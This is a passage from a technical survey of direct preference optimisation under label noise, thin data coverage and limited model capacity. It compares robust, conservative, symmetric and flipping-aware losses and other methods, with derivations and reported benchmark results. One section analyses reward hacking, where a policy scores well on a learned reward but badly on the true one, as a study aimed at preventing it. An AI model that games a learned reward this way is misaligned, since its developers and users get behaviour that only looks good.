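When we average the loss over random label reversals, the two $\ell(-v)$ terms cancel and exactly $\ell(v)$ remains. Robust DPO on noisy labels therefore has the same expected loss as plain DPO on correct labels.

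Since $\ell(-v)=\ell(v)+v$, both corrections amount to adding a straight line to DPO's loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{cons}}=\ell(v)+\varepsilon v,\qquad L_{\mathrm{rob}}=\ell(v)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,v.$$

Conservative DPO pulls margins down and robust DPO pushes them up, so the two corrections work in opposite directions. For the pair with a 90% majority and 20% reversals:

| Loss, with $\varepsilon=0.2$ | Best margin at $\tilde p=0.74$ | Best margin for one isolated label |
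|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.23 | infinite, loss approaches 0 |
| Conservative DPO | 2.96 | 6.93 |
| Robust DPO | 10.99 | infinite, loss falls without limit |
| $-\log\big((1-\varepsilon)\sigma(v)+\varepsilon\sigma(-v)\big)$ | 10.99 | infinite, loss approaches 0.22 |

Smoothing labels has the same effect on the average loss as reversing more of them, so conservative DPO moves further from the true margin. It does protect against overfitting, because an infinite margin no longer minimises the loss on a single label.

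Robust DPO recovers the true margin but makes overfitting worse. Its gradient weight, excluding the factor $\beta$, never drops below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.33 here. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate when the weight did not shrink.

The last row is the ordinary likelihood of a noisy label. Chowdhury and colleagues reject it as biased because its average over noisy labels differs from DPO's loss on correct labels. But its minimum is in the right place, and its gradient shrinks at large margins. It seems a better compromise than either of the named corrections, although it isn't convex.

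All these formulas need the error rate $\varepsilon$, which can't be determined from the labels for a pair. If 74% of the labels favour one response, the true majority could be 90% with a fifth of the labels reversed, or 74% with no errors. If a developer sets $\varepsilon=0.2$ when the labels contain no errors, robust DPO treats an 80% majority as unanimous, and for a 90% majority its loss has no minimum. Chowdhury and colleagues' theory assumes $\varepsilon$ is known, and in practice they choose it by cross-validation.

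Their error bound is for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalisation. With $n$ pairs and $d$ parameters, the learned policy's true reward falls short of the optimal policy's by at most the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt\kappa}{\gamma\beta(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how well the starting model's responses cover the features, and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins the policy class allows. The bound assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, response pairs sampled from the starting model, and data that cover every direction in feature space. To keep the same bound, a developer needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as with correct labels, which is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are reversed and 25 times when 40% are.

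That factor is the useful part of the result, because the bound itself is very large for realistic models. If the class allows scores as large as 42, which is the size of the right answer's log-probability in the blue-sky example, $\gamma$ is about $5\times10^{-8}$ at $\beta=0.1$. For neural networks, the bound on the parameter error also contains a term that more data doesn't remove.

In the main experiment, GPT2-Large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels reversed. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on correct labels. Standard DPO reached 0.88 on the noisy labels, and conservative DPO reached 0.83.

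The formulas predict this order. A classifier assigned every original label, so the labels would be unanimous without reversals. With 40% reversed, the best scaled margin $v$ is 0.41 for DPO, 0.08 for conservative DPO and infinite for robust DPO. A smaller $\beta$ would also have increased DPO's margins, so weaker regularisation may account for part of the improvement.

On a dialogue task with Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51% over the starting model's, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. Robust and conservative DPO both used $\varepsilon=0.1$.

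### Losses that resist reversals without the rate

Some losses need no estimate of $\varepsilon$. Suppose that $\ell(v)+\ell(-v)=K$ for every $v$, where $K$ is a constant. The average loss under random reversals is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(v)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-v)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(v)+\varepsilon K.$$

Reversing labels multiplies the average loss by a positive number and adds a constant. A policy with a lower average loss than another on correct labels therefore also has a lower average loss on noisy ones, however limited the policy class is.

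Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, apply this idea from classification to preference pairs and call the method SymPO. They test three such losses. The sigmoid loss is $1/(1+e^{v})$, and the ramp loss falls in a straight line from 1 at $v=-1$ to 0 at $v=1$ and is flat outside that range. The third is the straight line $1-v$.

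The drawback is that the loss can't measure the strength of a preference. With a share $p$ of labels for A, the average loss is $(2p-1)\,\ell(v)$ plus a constant, so the best margin $v$ depends only on which side has the majority. For the sigmoid loss, the best margin is infinite whether 51% or 99% of labels favour A. This fits the theorem in *Composite Binary Losses* that no convex proper loss is robust to random label reversals. SymPO's losses are not proper, and its sigmoid and ramp losses are not convex either.

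Nishimori and colleagues prove that strength isn't needed for a weaker goal. If a policy's log-ratios put all responses in the same order as the true reward, its expected reward is higher than the reference model's. Minimising a symmetric loss produces that order, provided that:

- the majority prefers the response with the higher reward
- every pair of responses can occur in the data
- the reference model gives every response some probability, and not all responses are equally good

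The guarantee is asymptotic, so it assumes unlimited data. It establishes only that the policy improves on the reference model, not that it is close to the best possible policy.

They also claim that the result covers asymmetric errors, where the error rate depends on whether the better response is in the first or second position. The proof averages the two rates over the dataset, which isn't enough if the positions carry information. Suppose that GPT-4's response always comes first and 40% of people prefer it. If annotators reverse 40% of the labels against it and none of the others, its share of the labels rises to $0.4+0.6\times0.4=0.64$. Most labels now favour GPT-4's response, so a symmetric loss learns to prefer it. The claim holds if each pair appears equally often in both orders.

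Their experiments used ordinary random reversals. In the first, a small network learned which of two handwritten digits was larger from 10,000 noisy comparisons. Accuracy on test pairs, averaged over five runs, was:

| Loss | No reversals | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Straight line | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
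| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

The theorem explains only part of this. With unlimited data the logistic loss would also rank the digits correctly, so the difference probably comes from overfitting during the 100 passes over the data. The logistic loss gives the most weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model, and many of those labels are wrong. The gradients of the sigmoid and ramp losses vanish on pairs whose labels strongly contradict the model. The linear loss weights all pairs equally, and it did worst when the labels were correct.

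In the second experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of model responses rated by GPT-4, the sigmoid loss had a win rate of 63.3% with no labels reversed and 60.7% with 40% reversed. DPO's win rate fell from 60.3% to 55.5%. The sigmoid loss therefore led by 3 points before any labels were reversed, over half its final lead of 5.2 points, perhaps because the original labels contained errors. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the lead grew from 1.3 to 2.5 points. They used the ten random seeds to generate responses, so the significance tests may not reflect how much separate training runs differ.

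Robust DPO did no better than DPO in this test, even with the true error rate, but errors in the appendix's formulas make that comparison doubtful. The robust DPO loss is printed with a minus sign before the second logarithm where there should be a plus, so it adds the $\ell(-v)$ term instead of subtracting it. The conservative DPO loss is printed with its two weights swapped. The experiments can't have used that conservative formula, because without reversed labels it would train the model towards the rejected responses, yet conservative DPO won 84.3% of comparisons on the dialogue data.

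### A partial defence of straight-line losses

The absolute loss meets the symmetry condition over a limited range:

$$|m-c|+|-m-c|=\begin{cases}2c & \text{if } -c\le m\le c,\\ 2|m| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

While every margin stays between $-c$ and $c$, randomly reversing labels only scales the average gradient of LPO's first term by $1-2\varepsilon$. Because LPO's target is 2.5 per token, its margins may stay in this range for much of a training run. This argument, which Wang and colleagues don't make, is a better theoretical case for a straight line than the ones they give. The hinge loss has the same property below its threshold, though about half of RePO's pairs ended up above that threshold.

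The defence doesn't extend to the rest of LPO. When a label is wrong, the penalty discourages lowering the probability of the worse response. The unequal weights can also turn wrong labels into a push against the response most people prefer. With LPO's 1 to 4 ratio for general tasks and a 90% majority for A, the average push on A's log-ratio is $0.9\times1-0.1\times4=+0.5$. With 20% of the labels reversed, it becomes $0.74\times1-0.26\times4=-0.3$. The margin still grows, at 60% of its former rate, but A becomes less likely until the penalty takes effect.

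Smooth losses are almost straight near zero, so they share some of this resistance early in training. For DPO's loss, $\ell(v)+\ell(-v)\approx1.39+v^2/4$, which barely changes while $v$ is small.

### Generalisation after a short training run

Im and Li analyse this early phase for DPO, IPO and SLiC together, asking how often the trained model would rank a new pair wrongly. Their setting has two possible one-token responses, and the better one depends on the prompt. Training adjusts only the network's last layer and stops before the decision boundary has turned far from its initial direction.

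They model the prompt embeddings as two clusters on a sphere, one for each correct answer. The angle between the cluster centres is $2\phi$, and $\gamma$ (a different quantity from the slope in the robust DPO bound) measures how tightly each cluster concentrates in $d$ dimensions. With $N$ training examples, the theorem allows random reversals up to a rate of

$$\varepsilon\le\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right).$$

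Below this threshold, with high probability, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. The reversal rate doesn't appear in this second expression. Reversals shorten the average difference between the two clusters but leave its direction roughly the same, so enough data can average them out. The number of examples must grow at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, up to logarithms, which is the same factor as in the bound for robust DPO. Removing the bias from the loss does not seem to remove the cost in data.

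The formal conditions are far stricter than the summary suggests. They require $\cos\phi<\gamma/(5(\gamma+2))$, a bound that is always below 0.2, and $\tan\phi\le\sqrt{\log N}$. The first condition makes $\tan\phi$ at least 4.9, so the second needs $\log N>24$, or more than 26 billion examples, whereas Im and Li tested the theory with 200 to 2,000 examples.

A second result holds without this restriction. Reversing labels with probability $1-\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$ gives the opposite dataset, and the model trained on it makes the opposite predictions. The expected error rate is therefore exactly one half at $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, and its second derivative is zero there, so the curve is nearly straight around that point.

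As the theory predicts, accuracy in the simulations stays high over a wide range of reversal rates and then drops towards 50% when clusters are tight, but declines much sooner when they are loose. Im and Li also fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two behaviours, with 10 runs at each noise level. The model was more robust on "willingness to make acausal trades", where the average embeddings of the two classes were 18.3 apart, than on "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were 5.1 apart. All three losses showed similar trends.

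They suggest measuring this separation before training and using a noise-aware method if the separation is small. The advice is easy to apply, but the evidence covers only two behaviours and responses of at most six tokens. The theory also gives no reason to prefer any of the three losses, since it covers only the phase in which they all move the model in nearly the same direction.

### When errors depend on the pair

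Im and Li expect their theorem to hold with the average error rate when the rate varies between pairs. But their proof requires errors to be unrelated to the embeddings. If annotators make most of their mistakes on one kind of pair, the average error rate can be low even though most labels of that kind are wrong.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested this with FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO). FA-DPO uses the likelihood of a noisy label, as in the last row of the table of corrections, but with a separate $\varepsilon$ for each pair. A logistic regression estimates $\varepsilon$ from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the model and the margin between them. Training alternates between this regression and the language model. If the estimated $\varepsilon$ exceeds one half, the gradient changes sign, and the language model is trained as if the label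 were reversed.

The tests used an error model built on features of this kind, and every pair with an error probability above 0.8 was reversed. FA-DPO's own regression received only the length features. The table gives the share of clean test pairs from UltraFeedback that Pythia-1B ranked correctly. ROPO is an earlier method whose loss mixes DPO's curve with the sigmoid loss.

| Method | No added errors | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
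|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| ROPO | 70.8% | 58.9% | 54.1% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

Methods built for a uniform error rate fail here because the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is negative on the affected pairs, so even a model trained with a symmetric loss would learn the wrong order for them. On Llama-3.1-8B with 40% reversed, FA-DPO ranked 78.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 65.0% for DPO and 64.0% for robust DPO.

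The theory behind FA-DPO is less complete than these results suggest. One theorem shows that the language model converges to the right preferences if the estimated error rates are accurate. Another shows that the error rates converge if the language model's preferences are already right. Neither shows that the two can correct each other if both start out wrong. In the experiments, a warm-up phase for the error model raised accuracy from 85.0% to 98.6% in one setting. The simulated errors also came from the same family of models that FA-DPO fits, which favours the method.

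Zhu and colleagues also let the error rate vary between pairs, but they weight individual tokens. They bound the bias that wrong labels cause in the gradient, add a penalty for departing from equal weights, and find the weights that minimise the sum:

$$w\propto\exp\big(-\lambda\,\eta\,\lVert\nabla\delta_t\rVert\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the pair's error rate, $\delta_t$ is the contribution of the tokens at position $t$ to the margin, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Because $\eta$ is unknown and computing a gradient for every token takes a lot of compute, the practical method replaces both with a comparison of how the chosen and rejected tokens' probabilities rank within the batch. PORT reports better results than methods that weight whole responses. The derivation justifies reducing the weight of influential tokens in doubtful pairs, but using ranks in place of $\eta$ and the gradients is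 a heuristic. PORT also detaches the weights, so the bound applies to single gradient steps and doesn't determine where training ends.

Another 2026 method, *PLC-DPO*, corrects the labels themselves. Any such method needs an assumption about what a mistake looks like. For example, FA-DPO's length features can help to undo the error if annotators wrongly reject long answers, but they could lead the method to reverse correct labels if people really do prefer short ones. A developer would need a set of carefully checked pairs to find out which had happened.

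## Too little data: coverage and model capacity

Correct labels can't make up for missing responses, because adding more pairs of other responses doesn't determine the probability of one that never appears. Statisticians measure this problem with a coverage coefficient. Let $\mu(y)$ be the probability that the data contain response $y$ when someone draws a response for a given prompt. The coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is

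$$K(\pi)=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\mu(y)},$$

averaged over prompts. It equals 1 when the policy and the data have the same distribution, and it grows as the policy relies on responses that are rare in the data. If the estimated rewards have a root-mean-square error of $e$ on the data, the average error on the policy's own responses is at most $e\sqrt{K(\pi)}$.

For example, suppose that 50% of the responses in the data are A, 49% are B and 1% are C, and that $e=0.1$.

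| Policy | $K(\pi)$ | Largest possible average error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B | 1.64 | 0.13 |
| always C | 100 | 1.0 |

If A is the best response, these data cover a good policy well, which is called single-policy coverage. All-policy coverage depends on the worst row that any policy could produce. Its value here is 100, and it becomes infinite if C never appears. Adding more pairs reduces $e$ but leaves $K$ unchanged.

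Coverage of a bad policy matters because nobody knows in advance that C is bad, and if its few labels happen to favour it, training will move towards it. A developer can either collect data on everything or use a pessimistic method, which scores poorly covered responses below their estimated quality.

### Offline and online training

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with RLHF when the preference pairs come from the reference model. Its global coverage condition limits the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for every possible policy, while its local condition limits the ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. For language models, the global limit would have to be extremely large. In the blue-sky example, a policy that always gave the right answer would have a ratio of $e^{42}$, or about $10^{18}$.

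To prove that DPO needs the global condition, they construct a case with three responses, one of which the reference model never produces. If DPO slightly underestimates the rewards of the other two, by $\varepsilon$ each, their total probability falls to $e^{-\varepsilon/\beta}$ and the rest goes to the third. With $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.01 gives the third response 9.5% of the probability, and an error of 0.1 gives it 63%. In both cases the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, so the KL-regularised objective is minus infinity.

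A real language model never gives a response exactly zero probability, so the divergence would be large but finite. The proof also shows only that a policy this bad can have small errors on the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* objects that DPO might never produce such a policy.

If $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared reward error on the data, the objective falls short of its best value by at most

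$$O\big(K_{\mathrm{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)\ \text{for DPO},\qquad O\big(K_{\mathrm{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)\ \text{for RLHF},$$

where the two constants are the largest ratios under each condition. The RLHF result assumes that the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, which keeps the KL divergence below $2R'/\beta$. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that limit is 20. A policy within it could still always give a response whose reference probability is $e^{-20}$, so $K_{\mathrm{local}}$ can exceed $10^8$. The local condition is weaker than the global one but hardly mild.

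RLHF's advantage comes from computing the KL penalty on the model's own responses. Song and colleagues add such a penalty to DPO in a method called HyPO, which samples new responses but doesn't need labels for them. HyPO also uses gradient detaching, which is harmless here because the detached formula gives, on average, the exact gradient of the KL divergence.

On Reddit summaries, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO, at 46.4% against 42.2% with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 50.5% against 44.4% with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, averaged over three seeds. Its KL divergence was also lower, at 27 against 45 with the smaller model and 49 against 69 with the larger. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO. HyPO still did worse than PPO on the summaries, so the missing KL penalty explains only part of the gap between offline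 and online training.

Counting responses also overstates the problem, because a language model generalises. Suppose that three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and the model's features place them at equal distances along a line. The data compare only the two worse ones. At $\beta=1$ DPO learns a gap of 1 between them, and the shared features extend the same gap to the best response. Starting from a third each, the probabilities become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both responses in the data lose probability, and the unseen best one gains it. (The example follows one by Song and colleagues, whose printed rewards make the wrong response the best.)

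In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, DPO raised the probability of the best response even though it never appeared in the data. When every response had its own parameter, the unseen responses gained probability on average, although some of them were bad. Generalisation can also fail. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes".

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

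Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting to thin data. They add a chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratio:

$$\tfrac12\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\Big)^2.$$

Write $z=\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. With both penalties at strength $\beta$, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives $r(y)=\beta(z+\log z)$ plus a constant for the prompt. DPO's version has only $\beta\log z$. The constant cancels as before, which leaves

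$$L=-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\,(m+e^{s_w}-e^{s_l})\big]\Big),$$

where the clip keeps its argument between $-2R$ and $2R$, and $R$ is the largest possible reward.

The new link function makes the policy react less strongly to an overestimated reward. Suppose the reference model gives a response a probability of 0.001, and an error puts its estimated reward 1 above that of every other response. With the KL penalty alone and $\beta=0.1$, the response's weight grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and its probability rises to 96%. With the chi-squared term added, its probability rises to only 0.9%.

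The loss also differs between the two outcomes for the blue-sky pair, whereas DPO's loss is the same for both. It is 0.26 when the right answer becomes more likely ($s_w=2$, $s_l=-3$) and 0.47 when both answers become less likely ($s_w=-3$, $s_l=-8$). But when both ratios are far below 1, the exponential terms nearly vanish and the loss behaves like DPO's.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, restate the guarantee. With $N$ pairs and a policy class $\Pi$, the learned policy falls short of a comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most the order of

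$$e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{K(\pi^*)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Only the coverage of $\pi^*$ appears. The bound assumes that labels follow Bradley-Terry, that the policy class contains the solution of the regularised problem, and that the pairs come from the reference model. The developer must also know $K(\pi^*)$ to set $\beta$. Otherwise $K(\pi^*)$ appears outside the square root.

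This is a full derivation with an error bound, so the changed link is better justified than most heuristic changes. But the guarantee doesn't apply to pairs that other models wrote.

### POWER and two kinds of bad luck

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) studies that case. It traces reward hacking, in which a policy does well on the learned reward but badly on the true one, to chance fluctuations in the labels for poorly covered responses. In Type I reward hacking, a bad response looks good by chance and the model learns to produce it. In Type II, a good response looks bad by chance, and a model that used to produce it gets worse.

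A single label can be enough to make DPO favour the worse response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a reward 1 lower than another's still wins 27% of comparisons. If the pair is isolated and its one label favours the worse response, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin for that response grows, so there is no finite best margin.

For Type I, they construct cases with three responses and rewards between 0 and 1 in which more than half the data cover the best response. DPO, IPO and SimPO all fall short of the best available policy by more than 0.15, with probability at least $1/(e(1+e))$, or about 10%. Chi-squared preference optimisation also fails if $\beta\le1/3$. The result holds for any number of pairs, presumably because the bad response gets rarer as the dataset grows. If the bad response appeared at a fixed frequency, enough labels would correct the error.

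For Type II, the starting model is already the best available, and training makes it worse by more than 0.1 with the same probability. Adding a likelihood term for the chosen response doesn't help there.

Their method, POWER, keeps the adversarial reward behind the likelihood term but replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{L_D(r)+\eta\Big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi'}[r]-\beta\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y)\log\pi(y)\Big)\Big\}.$$

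As before, $L_D$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the data, and $\pi'$ is a baseline, here the distribution of chosen responses. The entropy term favours spreading probability over many responses and involves no reference model. For a given reward, the best policy satisfies $r(y)=\beta\,w(y)(\log\pi(y)+1)$ plus a constant for the prompt. Setting $w(y)$ to one over the response's length and swapping the maximum and minimum gives, for one pair,

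$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[a_w-a_l+\frac1{n_w}-\frac1{n_l}\Big]\Big)-\eta\beta\,a_w,$$

where $a_w$ and $a_l$ are average log-probabilities per token and $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the lengths.

Dividing by length breaks DPO's derivation, but in this derivation the constant for the prompt isn't divided by length, so it cancels exactly. This justifies SimPO's length normalisation if one accepts the derivation's stated goal, but it doesn't justify SimPO's offset. For the blue-sky pair, the extra term is $1/20-1/15=-0.017$, and it shrinks for longer responses, whereas SimPO's recommended offsets are more than ten times as large.

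The theorem compares POWER's policy with any policy $\pi$ that has finite single-policy coverage. The shortfall in true reward is at most the order of

$$\frac1{\sqrt N}\Big[(K^2+1)(1+e^R)^2\,\iota+\log(L|V|)\Big],$$

where $K$ is a related coverage coefficient for reward differences, $\iota$ measures the size of the reward class, $L$ is the maximum length and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. It assumes Bradley-Terry labels, a true reward that lies in the class and between 0 and $R$, and prescribed values of $\eta$ and $\beta$. The swap needs regularity conditions as well. For 2,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, the last term is about 19. With ordinary entropy it could reach 23,500. The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ is the same large one as in the earlier analysis of the likelihood term.

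### Labels that change during training

POWER finds the best policy in the Type I case if $\eta$ is large enough, but still loses more than 0.2 in the Type II case. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore add dynamic labels. Each pair gets an adjustable label $l$, which starts at 1 and moves at rate $\gamma$ towards the value that would make the pair's gradient zero. Suppose that a share $f$ of the dataset compares two particular responses, a share $p$ of those labels favours A, and $v$ is A's log-probability minus B's. With learning rate $\alpha$, and treating each pair separately, they analyse

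$$\dot v=\alpha f g,\qquad \dot l=-\frac{\gamma}{2p-1}\,g,\qquad g=(2p-1)\,l-\big(\sigma(v)-(1-p)\big).$$

Their theorem states that rare pairs stay close to their starting values while common ones approach the preference in the data. The end point is easy to find by hand. Since $v/(\alpha f)+(2p-1)l/\gamma$ never changes, training stops where

$$v-v_0=\frac{\alpha f}{\gamma}\big(p-\sigma(v)\big).$$

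If the model starts with no preference between the two responses in a pair, and 90% of the labels favour A, it ends with a 51% preference for A when $\alpha f/\gamma=0.1$. If the pair is a thousand times as common, the model ends with an 88% preference. The preference never quite reaches 90%, so the error can shrink exponentially, as the theorem states, only for a limited training time.

The same equation gives the minimum of $f$ times the logistic loss plus $\frac{\gamma}{2\alpha}(v-v_0)^2$. In this simplified setting, dynamic labels are therefore equivalent to an ordinary loss with a quadratic penalty for moving the margin away from its starting value. The analysis also relies on some pairs occurring often, whereas most preference datasets label each pair once.

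The experiments used Llama-3-8B models. In the "base" set-ups the pairs came from other models, and in the "instruct" set-ups they came from the starting model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | HelpSteer2, base | HelpSteer2, instruct | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| DPO with likelihood term | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
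| Chi-squared | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 43.2% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| POWER with dynamic labels | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

Chi-squared preference optimisation matched or beat DPO when the pairs came from the starting model, and did much worse when they didn't. Its assumptions suggest this pattern, although researchers proposing a competing method ran the test. POWER without dynamic labels did about as well as SimPO in two set-ups and better in the other two. Dynamic labels added 2.0 to 3.6 points in every set-up. The full method didn't win every comparison. In the HelpSteer2 instruct set-up, it scored 34.8% on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, while the chi-squared method scored 35.8%.

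### An ensemble for data of unknown origin

Barla and colleagues want a guarantee that requires neither a reward model nor knowledge of who wrote the responses. Their method PEPO splits the preference pairs into $L$ subsets and trains a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) on each, using the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta m+\lambda)$. It then corrects the models' probabilities to put them on the same scale, and gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest of its $L$ corrected values.

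Suppose two models give A, B and C probabilities of (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.35, 0.05). Without the correction, the minimum is (0.6, 0.1, 0.05), which rescales to (0.80, 0.13, 0.07). C loses most of the probability the first model gave it because the models disagree about C.

To sample from this distribution, the developer draws a response from one model and keeps it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that model's probability for the response. In the example, the developer keeps 75% of draws, but sampling takes longer the more the models disagree.

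The shift $\lambda$ is an offset like SimPO's but with the opposite sign, so it reduces the margin. For a response that wins $k$ of $n$ comparisons, the theory sets $\lambda$ to the log-odds of $k/n$ minus the log-odds of $k/(n+2)$. This is 0.69 for 8 wins out of 10 and 0.095 for 80 out of 100, so the offset shrinks as comparisons accumulate. For a pair with only one label, the formula gives an infinite offset. In practice, Barla and colleagues tune $\lambda$ and find that it matters little.

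Their theorem covers the tabular case, in which every response has its own parameter and nothing generalises. With $|\mathcal X|$ prompts, $|\mathcal A|$ responses to each and rewards up to $R$, the shortfall is at most the order of

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{K(\pi^*)\,e^{R}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2\log(1/\delta)}{N}},\ \frac{K_\infty(\pi^*)\,e^{R}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2\log(1/\delta)}{\beta N}\right\},$$

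where $K_\infty$ is the largest ratio of $\pi^*$ to the data distribution. The theorem also requires $L=\lceil 3.5\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/\delta)\rceil$ models.

The single-policy coefficient improves on DPO, but the factor $|\mathcal A|^2$ offsets much of the benefit, because the bound is vacuous until there are more labels than possible pairs of responses, which never happens for text. Even with 100 prompts, 10 responses to each and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem requires 43 models, whereas the experiments used two or three. Most of the experiments also took the minimum token by token to save time, and the theorem doesn't cover this version.

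After training on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting Llama model on AlpacaEval 2, against 70.7% for the chi-squared method and 69.7% for DPO with a likelihood term. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. All these scores are from each method's best epoch. DPO's win rate rose and then fell sharply during training, whereas PEPO's levelled off with a suitable $L$. Part of PEPO's gain may come from less training per epoch, since each adapter trains on only a fraction of the pairs, or from combining several models in any way, since the other methods use only one.

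### A limit for every offline loss

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, ask how well any offline method could do. Their setting has one prompt, $d$ possible responses and $n$ pairs drawn from the starting model, with correct Bradley-Terry labels. The target policy $\pi^*$ is close to uniform, while the starting model may strongly favour one response. If the total difference between their log-odds can be as large as $R$, then for some target every method has an expected error of at least the order of

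$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\gtrsim\min\left\{\frac{e^R}{n},\frac1{d^2}\right\}.$$

To see why, take $d=10$ and $R=10$, and suppose the starting model makes one response $e^{10}$ times as likely as each of the others. Only about eight in 10,000 pairs then contain any response other than the most likely one. Ignoring constants, the lower bound stays at 0.01 until $n$ passes about 2.2 million.

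The bound doesn't depend on the loss. No curve, offset, penalty or detached gradient can extract information that the pairs don't contain, so a better loss can only get closer to the bound. The bound concerns matching the target on every response in the worst case. A policy can earn a high reward without doing that, so the bound doesn't contradict the single-policy guarantees.

Collecting new data can help where changing the loss can't. Kim and colleagues prove that when DPO is repeatedly trained on newly labelled pairs sampled from the updated model, each round improves coverage for the next. Reaching a parameter error of $\epsilon$ this way takes on the order of $K\log(1/\epsilon)$ pairs in total, where $K$ is their coverage coefficient, while offline training needs on the order of $K/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case. At $\epsilon=0.01$, that is roughly $5K$ pairs against $10{,}000K$. They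 also design a way to choose responses before training so that two rounds are enough.

### A model that can't express the reward

Full coverage and unlimited labels still don't guarantee a good result if the network can't represent the best policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proves that DPO then finds the closest reward that the network can express, where closeness means

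$$\sum_{a,b}n_{ab}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ab}\,\|\,p^\theta_{ab}\big).$$

Here $n_{ab}$ is the number of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ in the data, and $p^*_{ab}$ and $p^\theta_{ab}$ are the true and modelled probabilities that $a$ wins. If the network can match every preference, the sum is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the counts determine which errors remain after DPO training.

The paper's smallest example has three responses and one parameter. Let A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and let the policy be proportional to $(e^\theta,e^{-\theta},1)$. The reference model is the policy at $\theta=0$, which covers all three responses because it makes them equally likely. But the model can raise B above C only by lowering A. The table shows the result at $\beta=1$, worked out by hand.

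| Training | $\theta$ | A, B, C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.43 | 0.48, 0.21, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, 90% of pairs compare B with C | −0.60 | 0.16, 0.54, 0.30 | 0.87 |
| RLHF with the correct reward | 1.00 | 0.66, 0.09, 0.25 | 1.42 |

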